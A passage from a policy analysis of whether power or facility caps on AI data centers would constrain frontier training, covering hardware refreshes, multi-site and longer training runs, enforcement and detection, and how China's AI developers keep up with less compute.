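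Fortune (2026) reports that the big technology companies spread the cost of their AI chips over roughly five or six years. Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five in 2025, citing the faster pace of technology, "particularly in the area of artificial intelligence" (quoted in Dubach, *AI Capex Arms Race*). Meta lengthened its estimate the same year. The investor Michael Burry thinks the real replacement cycle is closer to two or three years, according to the National Law Review. According to *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal 2026), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, disagrees and argued in November 2026 that better software keeps old hardware productive.

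That dispute is about profit, and a chip can earn rent for nine years even if it is a poor choice for frontier training after three. Slow replacement would only delay the weakening of a cap by better chips. If an owner replaced a site's chips every four years and computation per watt improved 40% a year, each replacement would multiply the site's capacity by 3.8, so its long-run growth would still be 40% a year. On average, the site's chips would be two years old and provide about half the computation per watt of the newest ones.

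### Limits on construction, floor area and power

Governments could also freeze data centers by banning new ones or limiting floor area. Oak Ridge's published figures for the change from Titan to Frontier allow a rough comparison of these limits with a power limit. Titan's peak speed was about 20 petaflops (2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s), and the laboratory planned for Frontier to exceed 1,500 petaflops. Titan covered about 4,300 square feet, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's *Making Room for Frontier* (2020), and Frontier covers 7,300, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

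| Rule | Measure | Gain, Titan to Frontier | Yearly gain over nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on new construction | Speed per building | 75 | 1.62 |
| Limit on floor area | Speed per square foot | 44 | 1.52 |
| Limit on power | Speed per watt | 25 | 1.43 |

Under a ban on new construction, an owner can still gain by installing better chips, packing them more tightly and bringing in more power. A limit on floor area prevents only expansion into unused floor space. A limit on power leaves only the gain in efficiency. At these rates, a tenfold gap between the limit and a target would close in 4.8 years under the construction ban, 5.5 years under the area limit and 6.4 years under the power limit. These rates come from a single pair of scientific supercomputers. HPCwire reported a higher speed for Titan, 27 petaflops, which would lower all three gains by about a quarter without changing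 their order.

AI hardware could defeat the first two rules much faster. The British supercomputer Isambard-AI fits 5,280 GPUs into 12 cabinets, or 440 per cabinet, compared with 16 in NVIDIA's own design for a system with the same kind of chip. Cabinets differ in size, but *Isambard-AI* (2024) still puts the gain at an order of magnitude more GPUs in the same space. An owner could get this whole gain with chips that are already available.

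Suppose an older hall has 10 kW racks, and the owner replaces them with the same number of 120 kW racks. The hall then uses 12 times the power on the same floor. With the efficiency gain from the two refreshes in the worked example, it could do about 38 times as much computation, compared with 3.2 times under a power limit. The extra cooling equipment would take up space, and few sites could get 12 times the electricity. At sites that couldn't, the power supply would constrain the owner rather than the limit on floor area.

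A construction ban would stay effective longer if it also covered substations, power lines and cooling plants. According to insideHPC's *A Look Inside the US's 1st Exascale Supercomputer Facility* (2021), the Frontier supercomputer needed a new 2.5-mile high-voltage line, which a broad enough ban would have blocked. Such a ban would in effect limit each site's power to what it had when the law took effect.

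### What an outside observer would see

A refresh at constant power could easily go unnoticed. When Epoch's researchers don't know which chips a site uses, they infer them from the power that the cooling equipment suggests and from what the owner was probably buying when the site opened. A refresh need not change this evidence, because the new chips give off as much heat as the old ones and the opening date stays the same. If no news of the refreshes got out, an estimate for the site in the worked example could stay at 720,000 H100-equivalents while the true figure rose to 2.27 million.

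This is not a problem for an inspector who only has to enforce a power cap, because the refreshed site still complies. But a government estimating what developers could train under the cap would be wrong by a factor of three.

New cooling equipment is a possible but ambiguous sign of new chips. In September 2025 the owner of Colossus 1 was replacing air-cooled chillers with cooling towers. Epoch's estimate of the site's computing capacity fell from 276,000 H100-equivalents to 209,000, then returned to 276,000 in November. Nothing in Epoch's record suggests that any chips had left the building. Newer chips may bring more changes in cooling equipment. NVIDIA designed its 2026 racks to accept cooling water as warm as 45°C, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said they would need no chillers. Uptime Institute's *Next-gen GPUs may not need chillers* (2026) argues that data centers will still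 need them. If some owners remove their chillers, analysts will have to recognize unfamiliar equipment, and they have misread cooling equipment before. Epoch's staff once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious cooling fans outside.

Deliveries are a more direct sign. A gigawatt of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would fill roughly 3,500 to 4,400 racks. At 1.8 tonnes per rack, the shipment would weigh 6,000 to 8,000 tonnes and take several hundred truckloads, with a similar amount of old equipment going out. That traffic would be hard to spot in occasional satellite images if it were spread over months, but sales records and customs data could reveal the deliveries. Electricity use and heat should also drop while a hall is empty, though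 a grid operator would probably notice only if the owner emptied a large part of the site at once rather than working hall by hall.

### The missile freeze of 1972

Arms control offers a precedent for limiting structures while allowing upgrades to what they hold. In the SALT I Interim Agreement of May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles. Article IV let both countries modernize and replace their existing missiles and launchers (text hosted by the Federation of American Scientists), but they could not significantly enlarge the silos (Aerospace Corporation, 2021).

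But the agreement did not limit warheads, so both sides could put several on each missile (Arms Control Association, *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*). The United States already planned to do this. American briefing notes from the same month, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), projected that the new Minuteman III missile would raise the number of warheads on the Minuteman force from about 1,100 to about 2,100 without adding launchers.

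Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads inside each missile, just as they can measure a data center's cooling but cannot identify its chips. The limit on silo size did not stop engineers from fitting more into the same space, and a limit on floor area would not either.

The analogy between a facility cap and the freeze on missile launchers fails because a missile can lift only so much weight, which soon limits the number of warheads per launcher, while computation per watt could rise another hundredfold by about 2040. The freeze was also stricter in that it fixed the number of land-based launchers each country could have, whereas a company under a facility cap could keep adding sites.

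## Training across several sites, and for longer

A company that has filled one site to the cap can still get more computation out of today's chips by training one model across several linked sites or by training for more days.

### How sites share a run

In each training step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each of the model's parameters. Under data parallelism, every site holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. The sites then exchange gradients and apply the same combined update to every copy.

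Each exchange takes time. For sites connected in a ring, it is roughly:

exchange time = ring length × 5 microseconds per km + (parameters × bits per parameter) / bandwidth

The first term is delay. Light in optical fiber covers 1,000 km in 5 milliseconds, and better equipment can reduce that only slightly. The second term depends on model size, and for frontier models it is much larger than the first. An office internet line of 10 gigabits per second could carry the gradients of a 560-million-parameter model in about a second. The same line would need almost an hour per step for a model with 2 trillion parameters, the size of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. Developers therefore have to install far faster links or exchange updates less often.

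### A 10 GW run on 23 sites

The most detailed public design for the first option is in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, from October 2025. Its worked example has 23 sites spread from Illinois to Georgia, each next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. Together the sites draw 10 GW including cooling, an average of 435 MW each, and all would comply with a 1 GW cap.

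In 100 days at 30% utilization, the 23 sites complete 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Epoch's example is a model with 72 trillion parameters, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) in batches of 1.1 billion tokens. Training therefore takes 1.8 million steps, one every 4.8 seconds. Epoch allows 5% of that time, or about 250 milliseconds, for each exchange between sites, so the run takes at most five days longer than it would at a single site.

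The ring is 4,800 km long, which adds 24 milliseconds of delay. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients come to about 1.15 petabits (1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits), which a link of 6 petabits per second carries in 190 milliseconds. The total just fits in the time available. A link of that speed has 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but burying the fiber costs only about $290 million and the switches $120 million. Together that is less than 1% of the cost of the buildings, which is about $90 billion, and the racks of chips would cost another $150 billion.

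Some of the assumptions are pessimistic. Epoch treats the whole run as pretraining, the hardest kind of training to split across sites, and assumes that the chips sit idle during each exchange, though much of the exchange can overlap with computation. The assumed batch size is more doubtful, because Epoch extrapolated it from much smaller models and DeepSeek-V3's largest batch was only 63 million tokens. If batches had to be a tenth as large, the run would need ten times as many steps and the same network would make it about 45% longer, unless the developer could overlap most of the exchanges with computation.

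Epoch expects companies to build single sites of up to about a gigawatt first, and to spread a run over several sites only when they can't get enough power in one place. A single campus has fewer links that can fail, needs no permits for fiber across state lines, and allows training methods that require more communication. But this preference would do little to keep a facility cap effective, because the cap rules out the larger campus. A developer who wanted more than a gigawatt would have to link sites, which is a minor expense by Epoch's figures.

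### Exchanging updates less often

Google DeepMind researchers introduced the second option, a method called DiLoCo, in 2023. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps without contacting the others. The sites then share how their copies have changed, and an outer optimization step uses the average change to update all of them. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that sites can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality, which cuts traffic 500-fold. A later version, which sends the model in fragments while training continues and rounds the numbers it sends to 4 bits, needs about 100 times less bandwidth than ordinary data parallelism. That saving would reduce the bandwidth needed for the links in the 10 GW design from 6 petabits per second to 60 terabits per second, less than a third of MAREA's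 capacity.

But the copies drift apart between exchanges, which hurts the model more as the number of copies grows. In one set of experiments that Epoch AI cites, going from one copy to eight hurt the model as much as cutting its training compute by a factor of 1.5. A naive extrapolation gives a factor of 6 for 10,000 copies. On the same curve, eight 1 GW sites would provide as much effective compute as 5.3 sites with no such loss, and 23 would provide as much as about 12. The loss is substantial, but the developer would still have far more effective compute than one capped site could provide.

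Newer results suggest the loss may be smaller. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) divided the chips into eight groups that never waited for one another, while a central program merged whatever updates had arrived. The method used about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A 5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks, against 70.1 for conventional training, and scores were also about equal at 2 and 9 billion parameters. These averages might not clearly reveal a 1.5-fold difference in compute, and frontier models are far larger.

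Splitting a run also limits the damage from hardware failures. In a conventional run, one broken chip can stall all the others. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year. The conventional run spent 58% of its time on useful work, compared with 88% for the run split into eight groups. At that scale, the benefits of splitting could outweigh the drawbacks even for a developer with no cap. The method also worked with two generations of Google's TPUs in the same run, so an owner could combine older chips at one site with newer ones at another.

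*Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports a less encouraging result for a small model trained across three supercomputers. With the sites synchronizing every 1,000 steps, communication added only 6% to the training time. But the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 34.7, compared with 28.2 for a model trained centrally. The long interval may partly explain this, since the Google experiments synchronized each fragment every 24 steps. The test shows that low traffic can noticeably reduce quality, but it covered only one small model, so it is weak evidence about large ones.

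### The largest runs so far

Frontier developers already train across several buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and moved to several buildings for Llama 4. The links between the buildings can carry only a third to an eighth of the traffic that the networks inside them could send, but that was enough because only 11.3% of the traffic had to cross between buildings. Meta exchanges gradients at every step and considers only methods that leave the training result unchanged, so these runs do not depend on DiLoCo.

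Meta's newer cluster in New Albany, Ohio, called Prometheus, also links many buildings. Meta trained the Muse Wonder models on its first phase. Lee, Bayani and colleagues (2026) report in *Inside Prometheus* that the pretraining runs spent more than 85% of their time on useful work. Meta plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs. Lorica (2026) notes in *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* that the cluster's network spans more than 100 km.

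Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5 also trained on more than one cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. Most long-distance runs are tests by big companies or projects by smaller ones. Google DeepMind (2026) used links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second between four US regions. Lorica describes a run by the company Core Automation that used a 25-gigabit connection between the United States and Asia and slightly outperformed its baseline. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a model that volunteers trained over the ordinary internet.

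| Run | Size | Separation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 (Meta) | over 100,000 GPUs | buildings roughly 10 km apart |
| Prometheus (Meta) | hundreds of thousands of GPUs | network of over 100 km |
| Gemini 2.5 (Google) | 20–200 MW, by Epoch AI's estimate | nearby buildings |
| NVIDIA test, 2025 | 340 billion parameters | 1,000 km |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion parameters | open internet |
| Core Automation | about 32 billion parameters | 9,000 miles |
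| Google test, 2026 | 12 billion parameters | four US regions |

No run in the table combines frontier size with sites many hundreds of kilometers apart, but companies are moving in that direction. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a manager describes the company's new Fairwater data centers as a network of sites working on one job. Li and colleagues write that power shortages are pushing Meta to spread training over regions that may be more than 200 km apart. They built a test network with up to 500 km of coiled fiber, and in their tests and simulations the best-tuned setups trained up to 65% faster than Meta's production configuration. Long-distance training evidently needs a lot of new engineering, but Li and colleagues found nothing that would rule it out.

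Training over the public internet is a much smaller concern for a gigawatt cap. At the end of 2025, the largest pretraining runs done this way had used about 1,000 times less compute than Grok 4. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, but Epoch AI doubts that volunteer networks can gather frontier amounts of hardware this decade. Companies that can afford dedicated fiber have little reason to train over the public internet.

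How a cap would apply to Prometheus also depends on how it defines a data center. If each building counts separately, a company could put ten 1 GW buildings side by side and comply. Grid regulators have already met this problem, and a new rule in parts of the eastern United States, which Lorica describes, adds together related facilities within a mile of each other once their combined demand reaches 50 MW. A similar rule would stop a developer from avoiding the cap by dividing a campus on paper, but it would not cover a network 100 km wide. A regulator could instead count all sites joined by dedicated high-speed links as one facility. That would work for the training methods Meta uses now, but much less well if frontier developers could manage with the few gigabits per second that Google used.

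### Why reinforcement learning splits more easily

Reinforcement learning is the stage in which reasoning models practice on problems with checkable answers. Most of the machines only generate attempts, using a recent copy of the model, and send back text, which takes very little bandwidth compared with gradients. The copy can be slightly out of date, and in practice is often two to five updates old, so the machines can keep generating attempts while they receive the new version.

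Generating attempts also takes a large share of the hardware. Learning from an attempt takes about twice as many FLOP as producing it, but generation occupies chips for longer because they write text one token at a time and spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. The largest reinforcement learning run over the internet, INTELLECT-2, trained a 32-billion-parameter model with attempts from more than 800 machines. Epoch AI reports that generation used four times as much compute as updating the model. At that ratio, a 1 GW training site could use the output of four more 1 GW sites, connected by ordinary links.

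Developers do not publish the ratio for frontier models, and INTELLECT-2's was high partly because it discarded attempts that carried no information. Its developer trained the larger successor at a single site. But training in general is becoming easier to split across sites. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a change from one monolithic training job to a mixture that includes reinforcement learning and synthetic data, and Epoch AI expects that much of the compute in a real 10 GW run would go to those two.

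### Longer runs

Training compute is proportional to training time, so the gigawatt of H100s that completes 2.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days would reach 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8.6 months.

Very long runs are wasteful because the developer commits to chips and algorithms that soon become outdated. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date. A run of L years has to start L years earlier, with the methods and hardware of that time. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, then:

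effective compute on the release date ∝ L × e^(−gL)

This is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and hardware price-performance 1.35-fold, so g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4. The best length is then 0.72 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch's central estimate. Its confidence interval runs from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The best length for a training run depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. It is about 12 months if algorithms improve 2-fold a year, 6.3 months at 5-fold, and 4.6 months at 10-fold. Faster progress weakens a cap by letting developers get more from the same compute, but it also leaves them less to gain from long runs.

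The benefit is also smaller than the increase in raw FLOP. At Epoch's rates, an 8.6-month run completes 2.6 times as many FLOP as a 100-day run on the same hardware. But to finish on the same date, it has to start more than five months earlier, with older chips and methods, which reduces its advantage to 1.4-fold. A two-year run would end up about a third behind a 100-day run that finished on the same date.

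Owners can partly offset this by adding newer chips during a run. In 2022, Epoch AI's *The Longest Training Run* put the limit on a run's length at 1.2 years if developers can upgrade their hardware midway and 3 months if they can't. Upgrading has become more practical since then. Douillard and colleagues temporarily raised the number of groups in a run from 4 to 16 and finished in 62% of the original time, with no clear loss in quality.

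The length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Epoch AI projects that runs will reach the nine-month limit around 2027, although in a separate forecast it expects growth to slow to 10–20% a year because developers want short release cycles. A cap could encourage longer runs by removing one reason to keep them short, which is that a developer who waits can often train on a larger site the next year. But longer runs would increase compute only once, by a factor of two or three at most, while a company could keep adding compute by linking sites for as long as it can build them.

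### A cap on each site or on the total

A government could limit each developer's total power across all its data centers, so that splitting a training run between sites would not let the developer exceed the limit. The limit would also cover experiments, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly.

A limit on a company's total power is much stricter than a limit per site at the same number of megawatts. A 1 GW cap per site would not have affected OpenAI's fleet in late 2025, but a 1 GW cap on the total would have forced the company to give up almost half of that fleet. A government might therefore set the total high enough to protect existing services. A company could then switch chips from serving customers to training, so a 2 GW total would allow a 2 GW training run.

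Regulators would also have to decide whose limit the power counts toward at a site like New Carlisle, which Amazon owns but Anthropic uses. If the rule counted only the power a company owns, a developer could rent an unlimited amount. Counting the power a company uses would prevent this, but regulators would then need rental contracts as well as satellite images. They would need another rule for two developers who combine their allowances to train one model.

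A national total, such as Israel's planned ceiling of 1,300 MW, avoids most of these questions because it covers every company in the country. Israel's ceiling would still let all the country's sites, with a combined size just above New Carlisle's, join in a single run, and it would not stop Israeli companies from renting computing power abroad. In a country with many developers, a national total would also do little to limit the largest run. AI data centers worldwide had a capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and a national limit near a large country's share of that would be many times what any frontier run has used so far.

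Totals are harder to check than single sites. An inspector can measure one data center and compare it with a per-site cap, but checking a total requires a complete list of data centers and their users. But Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the regulation of computing power, told Transformer that even if data centers multiply, only around a dozen companies own the relevant ones (*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*).

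The most direct rule would limit the power a developer may use for one training run, wherever the chips are. Companies could then keep any number of sites for customers and experiments, but inspectors would have to know what the chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to do this at declared sites, such as power meters that show whether the reported work accounts for all the computing, and devices that record the data passing between chips. It treats satellite images as only a supplement. Much of the equipment does not exist yet or has never been seriously tested. The methods closest to ready, whistleblower programs and staff interviews, depend on how many employees are willing to talk.

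## What developers with less compute have achieved

No government has yet imposed a gigawatt cap to slow AI, but some developers already work with sites far smaller than that. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model that outperformed OpenAI's GPT-4 with roughly an eighth of the power. Cases like this show how quickly the power needed for a known capability can fall, but they are imperfect tests of a cap because these developers could borrow from larger rivals.

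### DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives the number of chips, the chip-hours and the amount of training data. OpenAI withheld the hardware and training compute from its report on GPT-4, so those figures come from a 2023 outside estimate by SemiAnalysis.

| | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
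| Chips | about 25,000 A100s (estimated) | 2,048 H800s (disclosed) |
| IT power | about 20 MW (estimated) | about 2.6 MW (calculated from disclosed chips) |
| Training time | 90–100 days (estimated) | about 57 days (calculated from disclosed chip-hours) |
| Training compute | about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP (estimated) | about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (calculated from disclosed size and data) |
| Score on MMLU | 86.4% (disclosed) | 88.5% (disclosed) |

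The H800 is a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China, with slower links between chips. With its share of the server it draws about 1.3 kW, compared with about 0.8 kW for the older A100. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and it learned from 14.8 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb, six operations per active parameter per token, gives its training compute:

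6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

GPT-4's run also lasted longer, so the two power figures understate the difference. Spread over 100 days, GPT-4's training would have needed about 19 MW and DeepSeek-V3's about 1.5 MW. That is a 13-fold fall in the 21 months between the releases, or 4.2-fold a year. The yearly fall combines a 2.8-fold reduction in FLOP with a 1.5-fold increase in computation per watt. Measured from August 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, the fall is about 3-fold a year.

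The estimate of GPT-4's training power could easily be wrong. If the true figure were half as large, the 4.2-fold rate would drop to about 2.8-fold. Treating the two models as equals, however, makes the rate too low, because DeepSeek could have matched GPT-4 with less power than it used. The models score about the same on MMLU, but on the harder GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek-V3 scored 59%, while GPT-4 scored about 39% in the test creators' evaluation.

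DeepSeek probably could not have developed the model on 2.6 MW, however, because the model's chip-hours leave out all the earlier research and test runs. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A 2.6 MW limit on each site would have allowed DeepSeek's final run, but the same limit on the whole company would probably have prevented the model.

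### Reasoning models and a model from 2026

DeepSeek followed OpenAI even more closely with reasoning models. OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well on some benchmarks, in January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and speculates that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. A tenfold reduction in compute in four months is far faster than the usual estimates of yearly progress. This is better evidence of how fast a developer can copy a new idea than of how fast algorithms improve.

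Zhipu's GLM-5, from February 2026, is a more recent open-weight model (anyone can download it). Zhipu disclosed 40 billion active parameters and 28.5 trillion training tokens, so pretraining took about 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the same rule of thumb. That is twice the compute of DeepSeek-V3 and a third of the estimate for GPT-4. About 2,000 H100s running at 40% utilization could complete the pretraining in 100 days, drawing 2.6 MW.

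GLM-5 is far more capable than GPT-4. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, its update, GLM-5.1, performs about as well on most public benchmarks as DeepSeek V4, which DeepSeek itself compares to GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. But the 2.6 MW covers only pretraining. Reinforcement learning has become a large part of training since DeepSeek-V3, and it could add a lot to GLM-5.1's total.

### China's compute and its lag

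The Chinese AI industry as a whole offers a broader test. Huawei's Horinger site is one of the country's largest AI data centers. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000, or 3 to 13%. They used Huawei's chip sales to work out which chips the buildings probably hold. Of the other Chinese sites they examined closely, only two are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

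Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) now estimates the site's IT power at 170 MW, so it provides about 40% as much computation per megawatt as Colossus 2. Chinese sites are also growing more slowly. Epoch projects 141,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger in early 2028, about 4% of what it expects at Meta's Hyperion that year.

Yet Horinger could complete about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, about 40 times what GLM-5 needed for pretraining. The size of the largest site therefore probably doesn't constrain Chinese developers. They have too few chips in total for training, experiments and serving customers, so their position resembles a limit on total compute more than a facility cap.

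Estimates of the total gap are smaller than the 14-fold difference between Colossus 2 and Horinger. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* projects that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much computing capacity as Chinese firms can use, counting what they rent abroad. Strict enforcement of US export controls would raise that to 12 times. For domestic chips alone the gap is wider, since Huawei will produce roughly 25 times less computing capacity than NVIDIA, according to Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*

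Smuggled chips explain part of the difference between those figures. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that more than 1.5 GW of restricted NVIDIA chips ended up in China, nearly nine times Horinger's power. Their public evidence is a mismatch in trade statistics. The server imports China records from Taiwan are worth 75 times the server exports Taiwan records to China, because many of the servers pass through other countries. Some are ordinary servers that no export rule covers, so the trade data are better evidence of large-scale smuggling than of any particular number of gigawatts.

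With this much less compute, Chinese developers trail American ones by months. CAISI, a US government testing center, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind the best US models (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*). DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, NDTV reported. Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese with American, and finds that open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. That gap in capability is similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

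Some of the disagreement comes from how people define a lag. The figures above mostly measure how long ago a US model reached the level that a Chinese model has now. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time a follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The forward-looking gap will be longer if the leader is speeding up. The lag also varies by subject, and a developer can catch up in programming while staying behind in other areas.

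### Why a constant lag is misleading

Simple arithmetic shows that a lag of months is about what one should expect from a tenfold compute gap. If leader and follower use equally good methods and their compute grows at the same rate, then:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

Frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year, and in the middle case algorithms also improve fivefold a year, so effective compute grows 25-fold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would trail by log 10 / log 25 = 0.72 years, or 8.6 months, and one with a sixth would trail by 6.7 months. Most of the measured lags are a little shorter than that, so Chinese developers seem to have some further advantage, but not an enormous one.

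The lag stays constant in this formula only because the follower's compute keeps growing as fast as the leader's. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that the overall US–China compute gap has not changed much, which would explain why the capability gap has not either. If a developer were capped and its rivals were not, the compute ratio would widen every year and the lag would grow with it. The Chinese record is therefore poor evidence that capped developers would stay within a few months of the uncapped frontier, because both sides were still expanding their compute.

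### How much distillation explains

The formula assumes that the follower's methods are as good as the leader's, and a follower has several ways to match them. The most controversial is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the stricter, original sense of the term, a smaller model learns from a larger model's full set of probabilities for each next token. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling from its Claude models.

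Distillation needs surprisingly little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to transfer much of R1's reasoning ability to smaller models from Alibaba. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax could have collected around 100 billion tokens from its alleged 10 million or more exchanges with Claude.

The compute saved by distillation is harder to estimate. The distilled Alibaba models needed orders of magnitude less pretraining compute for a given score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, but only several times less on GPQA Diamond. Epoch distrusts results that depend so much on the test and looks for models that stayed good across many subjects. Olmo 3, an open model whose training included distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but other improvements also contributed. People who compared answers from GPT-5 and its smaller, distilled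 version, GPT-5-mini, preferred the larger model only 56% of the time, though the smaller model does noticeably worse on some benchmarks.

Small models also lose much of what the teacher knows. These are results for versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 that learned from R1:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
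| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest distilled model comes fairly close to its teacher on MATH but scores almost two thirds lower on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. Judging distillation by MATH alone would therefore badly overestimate it. Distillation also does not replace reinforcement learning, so a developer that wants broad reasoning ability still has to build practice environments and pay for the training.

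Epoch concludes, in what it calls a weak guess, that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold without closing it. A separate estimate from inside DeepSeek roughly agrees. In October 2026, its researchers thought the lag could grow from about three to six months to nine months if US companies completely blocked distillation. The account comes from The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*, as relayed by Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At 25-fold growth a year, an extra three to six months corresponds to a factor of 2.2 to 5 in effective compute. Nine months is also close to the 8.6 months that the formula gives for a tenfold gap without distillation. Both estimates are guesses, and the DeepSeek researchers may have had their own reasons for optimism or pessimism, but they suggest that distillation provides a real, though limited, advantage.

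Parekh reports that Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September, which may test these guesses. Chinese researchers say the newest US models put a statistical fingerprint in their text and give worse answers to suspicious accounts. But if the Chinese lag grows over the next year, it will be hard to tell how much the policing contributed, because access to chips tightened at about the same time.

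### Published methods, talent and rented chips

Followers can also copy methods, either from published papers or by working out what a rival must have done. Often they only need to know that something works. In 2021 an academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of seeing the results of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, while knowing only the outline of its design. Epoch AI estimates that the team used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2, on 64 chips. RoseTTAFold scored 80% on the main accuracy measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2.

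Copying alone does not favor developers with little compute, because leaders can copy them in return. DeepSeek publishes its inventions, so any larger company can use them on more hardware. Epoch also does not think that better researchers explain the small lag. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and leading US companies can hire away the people they most want. Epoch expects companies with more compute to find new methods at least as fast as those with less, despite the best argument on the other side, which is that a shortage of compute may push researchers to take more risks on efficient designs.

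Rented computing is a more serious problem with using China as a test of small sites. Export controls restricted where NVIDIA's best chips could go, but Chinese companies could legally use them over the internet in other countries' data centers. The clearest example is Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese model that has come closest to the frontier. When it appeared in July 2026, it trailed only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the Artificial Analysis index, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Parekh, summarizing The Information's reporting, says that Moonshot got the vast majority of its NVIDIA computing from outside China and that this computing was vital to training K3.

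Kimi K3 is therefore weak evidence of what a developer can do with a site like Horinger. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, which would be more relevant if true. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If those chips draw as much power as Horinger's, about 1.5 kW each, the cluster would need 75 MW.

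The US government has since moved to end most of the renting. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced a rule in November under which data centers in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil now need a license to host advanced chips for Chinese users. Existing data centers have 90 days to get one. Moonshot has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba has warned the rule could affect its expansion abroad. Future Chinese models may therefore be a better test of restricted compute than any so far.

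### If nobody were allowed to be ahead

A cap on every developer in the world would remove much of what helped DeepSeek and Moonshot, because there would be no uncapped leader to copy. Developers could still distill from the best permitted model. This would help weaker companies catch up and give customers cheaper versions, but it would not raise the highest capability available.

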